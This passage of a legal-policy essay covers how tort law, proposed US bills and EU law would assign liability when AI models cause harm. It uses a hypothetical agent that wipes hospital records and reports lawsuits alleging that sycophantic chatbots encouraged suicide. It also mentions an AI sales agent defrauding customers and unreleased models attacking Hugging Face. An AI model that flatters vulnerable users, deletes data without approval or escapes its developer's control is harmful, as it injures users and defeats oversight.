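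Proportional liability applies a similar discount more generally. A defendant with a 60% chance of having caused the harm would pay 60% of the damages, rather than the full amount it would owe under the ordinary rule. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court used a version of this for women injured by a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy. The women could not identify the manufacturer, so the court let them recover from drug companies according to market share. Everyone in that case knew the drug was to blame but not who had made it, whereas the hospitals don't know whether the developer's carelessness made any difference.

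The main objection is that the developer would be paying hospitals that it probably did not harm. In seven disasters out of ten, the full two weeks of testing would have missed the fault too. Supporters reply that the developer would pay the right total over many cases, which is what matters for deterrence. A more practical difficulty is that nobody has figures for safety tests on a new model comparable to the survival statistics doctors have for cancer. The Massachusetts court limited its ruling to medical malpractice, and in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991) a California appeals court refused to adopt the idea even for malpractice. The hospitals would probably need a new statute.

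### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), although most legal scholars who write about AI want to replace it with something stricter. He argues that general-purpose models can do harm in too many ways for a specialised rule to cover. A developer might let thieves steal a model, publish one that anybody can modify, or lose control of one that it was using internally, as happened in the July attack on Hugging Face. Product liability would be hard to apply to that attack because nobody had sold the models, but the duty to take reasonable care applies to all of these activities.

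Negligence also takes account of benefits to the public, as in the example where a delay costs users $20 million. Ramakrishnan worries that strict liability would lead developers to withhold useful abilities. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, doubt that any single rule should dominate. They would use negligence for some harms and product liability, strict liability or new legislation for others.

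Ramakrishnan thinks negligence needs reform because the ordinary duty of care leaves some victims without compensation. If a carelessly tested AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer loses only money, and courts rarely recognise a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss to strangers. The same problem arises if a chatbot behaves sexually towards a child and causes severe distress without physical injury. Ramakrishnan would give developers a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a human committed them.

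This wider duty could help the hospitals, because a person who deliberately wiped ten hospitals' records without permission would be committing a crime. The ordinary duty might not cover the lost records if a court decided they were only a financial loss. The hospitals would still have to prove that the developer was careless.

Ramakrishnan bases the duty partly on the voluntary pledges themselves. Developers promised governments that they would guard against this kind of behaviour, and governments may have held back from regulating partly because of those promises. The doctrine of estoppel stops people from going back on something they led others to rely on. Ramakrishnan admits that applying it here would stretch the doctrine, since the victims themselves usually did not rely on any promise. It would also be hard to prove that any government would have acted differently without the pledges.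 And if the duty rested on pledges alone, a company could escape it by refusing to sign. Ramakrishnan has other grounds that would apply to every developer, including that developers make the agents, whereas an employer only hires its staff. New York's highest court has already let a fraud victim sue the fraudster's employer for careless supervision, in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023).

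### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

Ramakrishnan's other reform would let a plaintiff take a case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless, if the model had clearly malfunctioned. Courts already allow this for some accidents under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, which lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident of a kind that usually results from it. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) similarly propose using evidence of how an AI system operates as a proxy for human fault.

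Courts would need a definition of malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests several, including behaviour that would be a crime or intentional tort if a human did it, behaviour that violates clear expectations of safety, and behaviour that contravenes the developer's own specific intentions for the model. Under the last definition, any detailed rules a developer published for its model's behaviour would become the test of whether the model had malfunctioned.

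The reform is meant for plaintiffs who cannot find an expert. Many independent testers used to work at the big developers, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan expects that victims of the worst malfunctions could still find enough evidence, but that the cost would reduce their settlements or discourage them from suing.

A malfunction may not be good evidence of carelessness. In the hospital example, a developer that finishes its testing has a 14% chance of disaster, compared with 20% for one that stops early. If half of all developers finished and half stopped early, those that stopped early would account for 59% of disasters (20 out of every 34). A jury that inferred carelessness from the disaster alone would be wrong about 41% of the time.

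The stronger version deals with this better, because a developer that had kept its promise could defend itself with its test records, which the developer in the example could not do. That would give companies a reason to finish and document their tests. But Ramakrishnan's inference covers only carelessness, so the hospitals would still have to prove causation.

### Whether courts are up to it

AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* objects that judges without deep technical expertise could shape AI development in unintended ways while both the technology and society's expectations of it are still changing. Juries have even less technical expertise than judges. Courts rely on experts in cases about surgery and aircraft design, but independent experts on frontier models are harder to find. The malfunction rule would let some plaintiffs proceed without an expert, which makes suing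 easier but leaves the jury with less information.

Safety commitments make a jury's job easier because jurors can see that a company promised two weeks of testing and did one, even if they don't understand the test. They still need help deciding whether the second week was worth running, and a jury that skips this question will punish companies for promising more than reasonable care required.

Rulings also arrive late, so a verdict about how a company tested a chatbot in 2024 may be of little use to engineers testing teams of AI agents several years later. A general lesson, such as "finish the tests you announced", would stay useful longer than a ruling on a particular technique. Ramakrishnan does not think courts are enough and also calls for regulation, partly because fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from looking for risks and because damages cannot fully deter a company that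 is unable to pay them.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known lawsuit over shortened safety testing is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued in San Francisco that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that OpenAI moved up the release of GPT-4o to beat a Google announcement in May 2024 and compressed months of planned safety testing into one week.

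If that is true, it is strong evidence of carelessness, but the Raines face the same difficulty as the hospitals. OpenAI could argue that the missing tests would have consisted mostly of short exchanges, and so would not have revealed a fault that developed over months of conversation. The Raines also say that OpenAI already had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. Extending that safeguard would have cost relatively little, and the Raines can more easily argue that it would have interrupted the conversations.

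OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, it said that Adam had broken ChatGPT's terms of use and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both points are about causation and don't depend on how long the company tested the model.

Plaintiffs in seven other suits, filed in November 2025, make similar allegations about testing. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), they claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. Tech Justice Law, one of the groups behind the suits, says the company bypassed meaningful safety testing. Internal warnings would be particularly useful to the plaintiffs because a company that knew of a danger cannot easily argue that it had no reason to keep testing.

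When the victim is a stranger, OpenAI can also dispute that it owed the victim a duty. A woman is suing the company in Florida over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

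In February 2026 the San Francisco court consolidated *Raine* with similar cases, twelve in all according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that in July plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge there were about two dozen suits and could soon be 50 or more. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more in October, each with a negligence claim. The same week, eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

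A federal case over two deaths is proceeding separately from the state litigation. The judge refused to pause it because the state litigation would not resolve all of its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). State and federal juries could therefore reach different conclusions about the same company's conduct.

When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* on 1 December 2026, the families did not yet know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT that February.

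## Treating the AI model as a product

The Raines' strict product liability claim does not require them to prove that OpenAI was careless, but it fails if ChatGPT is not a product. American courts have not settled whether it is one.

### Product, service or speech

Product liability applies to the maker of a defective product and to the distributors and retailers that passed it on. A service provider is normally liable only if it was careless. If a chatbot's answers count as speech, the First Amendment may defeat both kinds of claim.

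In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to pick what they ate. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable, because product liability covers the physical book and not the ideas in it. The court contrasted the encyclopedia with aeronautical charts, which pilots use as tools and other courts had treated as products. It suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. A chatbot that recommends a mushroom resembles the encyclopedia, while an agent that manages hospital records is closer to the charts.

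Courts disagree about whether even ordinary software is a product. Ramakrishnan cites a Missouri appeals court that treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in 2025, and a California trial judge who decided in 2023 that social media platforms are not products but let the negligence claims against them continue. The California decision does not bind the judge in *Raine*, but OpenAI can cite it.

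### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first major ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, its two founders and Google. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims go ahead.

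The defendants argued that the app was a service, but Conway held that it was a product where the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Product liability could therefore cover Garcia's complaint that the developer had built characters that insisted they were real people, but not an objection to the ideas in a conversation. The line is hard to draw for a chatbot that flatters its users, because its agreement with a suicidal teenager is an expression, but its tendency to agree comes from how the company trained it.

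Google did not make the app, but Garcia alleged that the underlying model began at Google and that Google helped build it into the app. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* (2025), Conway accepted that Google could be liable as a component manufacturer if these allegations were true. Developers that supply models for other companies' apps could face the same claim.

The defendants also argued that users have a First Amendment right to receive what the characters say. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared the app to video games and social media, both of which the First Amendment protects, without explaining why words strung together by a language model are speech.

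Conway was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other judges can follow *Garcia* but do not have to.

### What makes a model defective

Once a court accepts that a model is a product, the plaintiff usually has to show that its design was defective or that it came without adequate warnings. States use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective.

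Under one test, a product's design is defective if the seller could have used a reasonable alternative, meaning a safer design at an acceptable cost. California makes this easier for plaintiffs. Once they show that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer's safety claim can supply the alternative design. If its framework promises that its agents will ask a person before deleting anything, the developer can hardly argue that this was impractical.

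The alternative-design test is a poor fit for a promise about testing. Ramakrishnan points out that developers largely discover a model's behaviour through training rather than design it. A plaintiff's only complaint may be that the developer didn't test enough to notice a dangerous tendency. Asking jurors to consider the cost of "an alternative design" in such a case is likely to confuse them.

The other test is whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, which can depend on how it was advertised. In *Leichtamer v. American Motors* (1981), a case about a Jeep that overturned on a steep slope, the Ohio Supreme Court considered television advertisements of Jeeps on steep hills highly relevant to what buyers expected. By the same reasoning, a developer that calls its model safe raises its users' expectations, perhaps even if its wording is too vague to support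 a deception claim. The test works less well when the injured party never used the product. California has let injured bystanders sue manufacturers since 1969, but the hospitals had no expectations of the agent, so a court may instead ask what the developer's customer expected.

A product can also be defective because the seller failed to warn of a risk it knew about or should have foreseen. A developer's risk report is good evidence of what the developer knew. The report may not be an adequate warning, since few customers read such reports and reassuring statements elsewhere can negate a warning. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), the California Supreme Court held that a jury could find that a drug company had promoted an antibiotic so heavily that doctors disregarded the printed warnings.

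Companies also use safety claims in their defence. In its answer in *Raine*, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI asserts that GPT-4o passed thorough testing, "as shown by the safety scorecard" that the company publishes. Relying on the scorecard gives the Raines a reason to demand the test records behind it.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) in the U.S. Congress in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products throughout the country and create a federal claim against their developers, including for harm that came before the law. A plaintiff would have to prove one of four grounds, and that it was a proximate cause of the harm (one close enough for the law to hold the developer responsible):

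- **Careless design:** the developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system.
- **Careless warnings:** it failed to take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings.
- **Broken warranty:** it gave an express warranty and the system did not conform to it.
- **Dangerous defect:** the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it, even if the developer took all possible care.

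The bill's definition of design includes testing, auditing and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. This partly answers Ramakrishnan's objection, because a plaintiff could argue that testing for two weeks instead of one was a reasonable alternative design. A design claim would require such an alternative unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill contains no test for a dangerous defect. Courts might use a consumer expectations test, because the phrase "unreasonably dangerous" comes from an older summary of case law whose commentary relies on those expectations.

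The bill defines an express warranty as "any material, positive statement, affirmation of fact, promise, or description" relating to the system. That is wide enough to cover many statements in system cards, framework commitments and interviews, though a court would probably exclude puffery as immaterial. Unlike the Uniform Commercial Code, the bill does not require the statement to be part of a bargain. It also does not limit warranty claims to customers, although developers could point out that the only claims it expressly allows non-customers to bring are those over dangerous defects.

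Because the system itself must fail to conform to a promise, promises about how it behaves are more useful than promises about what its developer will do. For example, an agent can fail to conform to a statement that it asks before deleting files, but not to its developer's promise to publish a risk report every six months.

In a suit over careless design, the bill would let a jury infer that a defect caused the harm without proof of a specific defect. The incident would have to be of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, and other causes could not fully explain it. This inference is broader than Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, which covers only carelessness, but the plaintiff would still have to connect the developer's carelessness to the harm. Oddly, the bill does not extend the inference to dangerous defects, where it would help plaintiffs most.

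A system that violates a safety statute or regulation would automatically count as defective with respect to the risks the law was meant to reduce. Compliance would be evidence in the developer's favour but not a complete defence. Breaking a voluntary commitment would not automatically make a system defective unless a statute had turned that commitment into a duty.

Finally, the bill prohibits contracts and terms of service that waive people's rights, bar them from a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability. That would probably invalidate clauses that ban class actions or force users into private arbitration. A modest cap on damages might survive, but a $2 million cap on a loss of hundreds of millions probably would not.

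The bill has made little progress. On 3 August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it only as introduced, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. It has support from both parties, though. PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, lists two Republicans (including Hawley), a Democrat and an independent as cosponsors. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a later proposal with very similar rules.

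Two newer proposals focus on agents. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties such as the hospitals to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

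### A model bill for the states

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a bill for state legislatures to adopt. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would treat a frontier model as a product, even if customers use it as an online service, and its developer as the manufacturer. Courts would keep their state's existing tests for defects but would also have to consider how well people could control the model, what security it had and how the developer tested it before release.

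Under the testing factor, a court would consider whether testers had enough "independence, expertise, time, and access". In the hospital example, the promise of two weeks of testing would be good evidence that one week was too short. Developers would have to keep test records for six years. If a developer could not produce them, the court could assume that the records would have hurt the developer's case.

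The bill applies more widely than the Institute's summary, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), suggests. The summary describes the covered models as trained with 10²⁶ computing operations, but the bill defines a frontier model by its abilities, so it covers a company that controls one however little computing power was used to train it.

Plaintiffs would still have to prove a defect. The Future of Life Institute (2026) calls this "a significant hurdle" in arguing for a separate bill that would remove the requirement when the harm is catastrophic.

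### Dividing the blame

Someone injured by an AI agent could sue the company that developed the model, the business that deployed the agent, anyone who modified it, or the user who gave the instructions.

The AI LEAD Act puts most of the responsibility on developers. A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it deliberately misused the system or substantially modified it. A change is substantial if it alters the system's purpose, function or design and the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. The developer would escape liability for a dangerous defect only if such a change was the sole cause of the harm. Foreseeable misuse would not excuse the developer. Because the bill's definition of a deployer includes people who use AI for personal purposes, someone who tricked a chatbot into helping with a fraud could be liable alongside its developer.

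Courts would have to dismiss an innocent deployer if the developer was before the court and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or out of reach, the deployer would be liable in its place and could try to recover the money from the developer later. If both were at fault, each would be "jointly and severally liable" for the portion it caused. This wording is confusing because joint and several liability normally lets a victim collect the full amount from either defendant.

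The Institute's bill makes it harder for developers to blame others. A developer would have to prove that someone else's alteration was unforeseeable and was the proximate cause of the harm. Routine fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) would never qualify. Deployers and distributors could also be jointly liable, although the Future of Life Institute says in its summary that liability falls only on frontier developers.

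Contracts can undo any such division. In an indemnity clause, one party agrees to cover the other's legal costs and damages, so a developer with enough bargaining power can make its customers pay for defects in its model. If a customer could afford the hospitals' $400 million, an indemnity would leave the developer with no financial reason to finish the testing. The Institute's bill would void these clauses. The AI LEAD Act does not mention them, and developers could argue that an indemnity shifts the cost to the customer without limiting anyone's liability to the victim.

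California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame other people. The Institute's bill would rule out the defence that a model acted unexpectedly. These bans may change little in practice. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had answered a complaint about a model's dangerous behaviour by arguing that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

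### Objections

Critics fear that such bills will discourage innovation. Durbin and Hawley reply, in a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, that their bill does not prescribe how companies must develop their systems. That is true, but it also means that developers cannot know in advance which precautions are enough. A better reply is that manufacturers of other goods are already subject to similar rules. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill even borrows from a model act by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a pro-business group.

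The bill's definition of an AI system is harder to defend. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that it covers software that uses algorithms to make or assist in decisions. A spreadsheet that forecasts sales would probably qualify. Plaintiffs would have to prove a defect and a resulting harm, so most small software companies wouldn't lose, but they would still bear the cost of being sued. The Institute's narrower definition avoids this problem but also excludes systems built for a single task, such as diagnosing cancer.

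Free-speech advocates object to *Garcia*. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls Conway's First Amendment analysis cursory and argues that courts have barred similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises the ruling. The critics have a point, since Conway mostly postponed the First Amendment question. But the defence is much stronger for a chatbot's opinions than for an agent's actions, such as a command to delete a database, which is not an idea that anyone has a right to hear.

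Ramakrishnan's objection about the Hugging Face attack is that product liability requires a sale or distribution. The objection applies equally to stolen models and, almost certainly, to models released openly without a commercial motive. The AI LEAD Act has much the same gap, because its tests for defects refer to the time of "sale or distribution". The Institute's bill handles open releases better, because it treats a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) as a manufacturer.

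Both bills would leave negligence claims available to fill the gaps. Ramakrishnan replies that a product claim can undermine a negligence claim in the same trial. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court ruled that a jury could not find the company negligent in designing a car after finding that the design was not defective. A jury that saw nothing wrong with a model's design might feel obliged to excuse a lack of testing.

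### The hospitals under the AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act would remove one of the hospitals' difficulties. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, so it would not matter whether lost records count as property.

The hospitals' warranty claim over the broken promise would fail, even though two weeks of outside testing is a material promise about the model and a model with one week of testing does not conform to it. The 30% figure again means that a model that did conform would probably have had the same fault. A claim for careless design based on the testing fails for the same reason. As in negligence, the hospitals would do better to argue that the developer should have made its agents ask for approval before deleting records, which would count as a reasonable alternative design.

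They could also claim that the developer should have warned its customer that testing had stopped early. They would have to show that the developer should have foreseen the danger, and that the customer, if warned, would have kept the agent away from their records.

Like full strict liability, the dangerous-defect claim avoids the 30% figure, but the hospitals would also have to prove that the fault made the model unreasonably dangerous. The developer would owe the same damages whether or not it had kept its promise, so the threshold of about 21% applies.

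The promise would have a larger financial effect if it influenced the jury. Suppose the hospitals had a 60% chance of winning against a developer that broke its promise and a 40% chance against one that could show two weeks of test records. The expected cost would be $48 million for the first developer and $22.4 million for the second, a difference of $25.6 million. With a 50% chance against both, the difference would be only $12 million.

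However, the hospitals might not be able to sue. The bill gives the right to sue to attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled that "individual" in another federal statute meant a human being, and a hospital is normally a corporation. The hospitals could reply that the bill's heading refers to harm to a "business or consumer". If they lost that argument, patients could still sue over their own losses, and the U.S. Attorney General could seek civil penalties, for which the bill sets no amount. Congress could fix this by replacing "individual" with "person", which the bill already defines to include corporations.

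## What the European Union and other jurisdictions have chosen

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product, which settles for the EU a question that divides American courts. It makes the manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer was careful. The directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Victims sue under the national laws that each member state must pass to carry it out.

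### Who counts as a manufacturer

The directive covers software whether customers install it or use it over the internet. Its recitals, the explanatory notes that guide courts, name the providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A business that builds a developer's model into its own agent is the manufacturer of the agent, and the model is a component. If the model was defective, a victim can recover the full amount from either company. Neither company can use a contract to limit what the victim recovers, or reduce its liability by showing that a hacker helped cause the harm.

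The EU's highest court held in *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021) that information is not a product. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and one reader had a toxic reaction. The court ruled that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, much as the American court did with the mushroom encyclopedia. Harmful advice from a chatbot may raise the same difficulty. The exception should not matter in the hospital example, because the agent there deletes files rather than giving advice.

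The directive also applies only once a company has supplied a product in the EU or put it to commercial use there. OpenAI had not released the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face, so a victim of that attack would probably have had to rely on a different law.

### How a promise affects what counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Judges must consider how the manufacturer presented the product, so a safety claim can raise the standard, especially a claim about behaviour, such as a promise that agents will ask before deleting files.

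Warnings do much less to lower the standard. Under the recitals, a manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect, and if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, it is liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A developer would therefore get less protection from a frank risk report than it might hope.

Promises about testing matter less here, as they do under the AI LEAD Act, because the court considers how safe the public at large may expect the product to be, not what one customer had read. For example, the public does not expect an agent to wipe ten hospitals' records, whether outsiders tested it for one week or two.

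### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The company may have to compile new documents and explain them in terms a layperson can follow. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged in many member states, so an executive's email asking the company's own lawyer about ending the tests early might reach the court.

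Courts must presume that a product was defective if any of these is true:

- the company failed to disclose the evidence it had to disclose
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, as when a glass bottle explodes.

If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes causation too. If technical complexity makes the defect or causation excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that it is likely. Someone suing over an AI system does not have to explain how the system works to qualify for this lower standard. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

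Breaking a voluntary promise does not trigger the second presumption, which requires a breach of a mandatory safety rule. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, contains such rules for "high-risk" systems, but claimants cannot use them yet because the EU has deferred them to December 2027 and August 2028 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

Business groups dislike this part of the directive most. The German chambers of commerce, in DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), urged legislators to keep the disclosure rules procedurally fair. The European Justice Forum, a business coalition, wants the Commission to give guidance on the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. Businesses have some reason to worry about uneven treatment, since Reed Smith found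 that Finland and Sweden had drafted a looser version of the "excessively difficult" condition. But a claimant who cannot show that a defect is even likely will still lose unless another presumption applies.

### Defences and time limits

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances, and Finland does not allow it. The defence should fail in the hospital example, because a second week of testing with existing methods had a 30% chance of finding the fault. That figure defeats the hospitals' negligence claim, but it would help anyone suing under the directive.

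Manufacturers can also normally argue that a defect arose after they supplied the product. They cannot argue this about software they still control, including software that lacks a necessary safety update. A developer that runs its model on its own servers may control it for as long as it is in use.

Victims have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. They lose the right altogether ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period.

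### Patients can claim, hospitals cannot

The EU excluded the hospitals deliberately, while the AI LEAD Act may do so by accident. Only human beings can claim under the directive, and they cannot claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes. The recitals are stricter about data, ruling out compensation even if the use is only partly professional, so a patient could not claim for the loss of the hospital's records about them either.

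If a doctor prescribed the wrong drug because an allergy record had been lost, an injured patient could recover medical costs, lost income and, where national law allows it, compensation for pain. A hospital or insurer that had already compensated the patient might be able to take over the claim.

These claims would probably be too small to give the promise financial weight. Suppose the disaster caused $20 million in injuries to patients. Skipping the second week of tests raised the chance of disaster by six percentage points, so it added at most $1.2 million to the developer's expected payments to patients, but it saved the developer $5 million. Even if every patient was certain to sue and win, their injuries would have to exceed about $83 million before the developer had a financial reason to finish the tests.

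Losses between businesses therefore depend on contracts and national law, which the directive leaves in place. A seller's contract can make its customers bear purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan does this with losses caused by its AI agent. The hospitals have no contract with the developer, so they would have to sue for carelessness, and their chances of winning would vary by country. German law generally does not compensate people who have no contract with the defendant for purely financial loss or for lost chances. French law covers both, so a French court could award each hospital 30% of its loss, which could be enough to give the promise financial weight.

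### Which countries are ready

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass their laws. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the governing coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Sweden will be late, because the bill described in Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament, Januschewsky (2026) complained in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

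The delay matters because a person cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. A patient injured in Austria would have to rely on existing Austrian law, which judges must interpret as closely to the directive as the law's wording permits, or try to recover the loss from the Austrian state.

### The AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the EU abandoned, would have been more useful to the hospitals. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in September 2022 to go with the new product rules. It covered claims for carelessness, which companies as well as individuals could have brought for any kind of loss that national law recognised.

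The proposal would have let courts presume that a developer's carelessness caused what its AI system did. The claimant would first have had to show that the developer had broken a legal duty of care meant to prevent such harm, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, and that the output caused the damage. For systems outside the AI Act's high-risk category, the presumption would have applied only if the judge considered causation excessively difficult to prove. Courts could also have ordered providers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and presumed carelessness if they refused.

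The presumption was aimed at the hospitals' main problem but might not have solved it. A judge could doubt that skipping a test with a 30% chance of success was "reasonably likely" to have made a difference, and the developer could use the same figure to rebut the presumption. A voluntary promise is also not a legal duty of care, so the hospitals would first have had to persuade the court that the law itself required the second week.

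Industry associations argued that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive made the proposal unnecessary, and several governments also had doubts. In January 2025 Kosma Złotowski, who was drafting the opinion of the European Parliament's internal market committee, called the proposal premature. The Commission announced in February that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The announcement came within a day of a speech in Paris in which JD Vance, the American vice-president, attacked European regulation of AI. Axel Voss, who was steering the proposal through Parliament, blamed lobbying by technology companies. The timing looks bad for the Commission, but the proposal had already been stuck for more than two years.

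Andrea Bertolini's July 2025 study for Parliament's legal affairs committee recommended a stronger regime, with strict liability for high-risk systems and a single company responsible to the victim. Politicians took up the subject again after the summer's incidents with AI agents. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new European approach. One question in that debate, which the Product Liability Directive largely leaves unresolved, is who should pay when a system causes harm during testing.

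### A voluntary code with fines behind it

The EU's AI Act puts more direct pressure on safety promises. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice published in July 2025 details how to do this. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must find another adequate way to show it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

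Under that chapter, a company writes a safety framework, gives it to the Commission's AI Office and commits to following it. It also reports on each model before release and, with some exceptions, brings in independent evaluators. The company can revise its framework but must record what it changed and why. It can also leave the code, but it would still have its duties under the Act, whereas an American company that drops a purely voluntary pledge has no such duties.

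A signatory that ignores its own framework loses its easiest evidence of compliance and gives the AI Office a reason to investigate, although breaking the code is not an offence in itself. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models that break the Act up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Suppose the developer in the hospital example has a turnover of $2 billion and included its promise of two weeks of outside testing in the framework it gave to the AI Office. The maximum fine is $60 million, so the promise has financial weight if the chance of that fine is above about 8.3%. If the Commission would impose only a tenth of the maximum, the chance would have to exceed about 83%. The Commission, like California, can impose a fine before a disaster happens, but the hospitals would receive none of the money.

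Consumer law adds a further penalty for companies that break promises they advertise. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a company that says it is bound by a code of conduct and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it can be guilty of misleading consumers, if the claim was likely to affect their decisions. A commitment to two weeks of outside testing is firm and verifiable, but Anthropic's roadmap goals are probably neither. Consumers harmed by the deception can seek compensation under the directive, but businesses, including the hospitals, cannot. In November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a new regulation, according to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026).

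### Britain, China and Brazil

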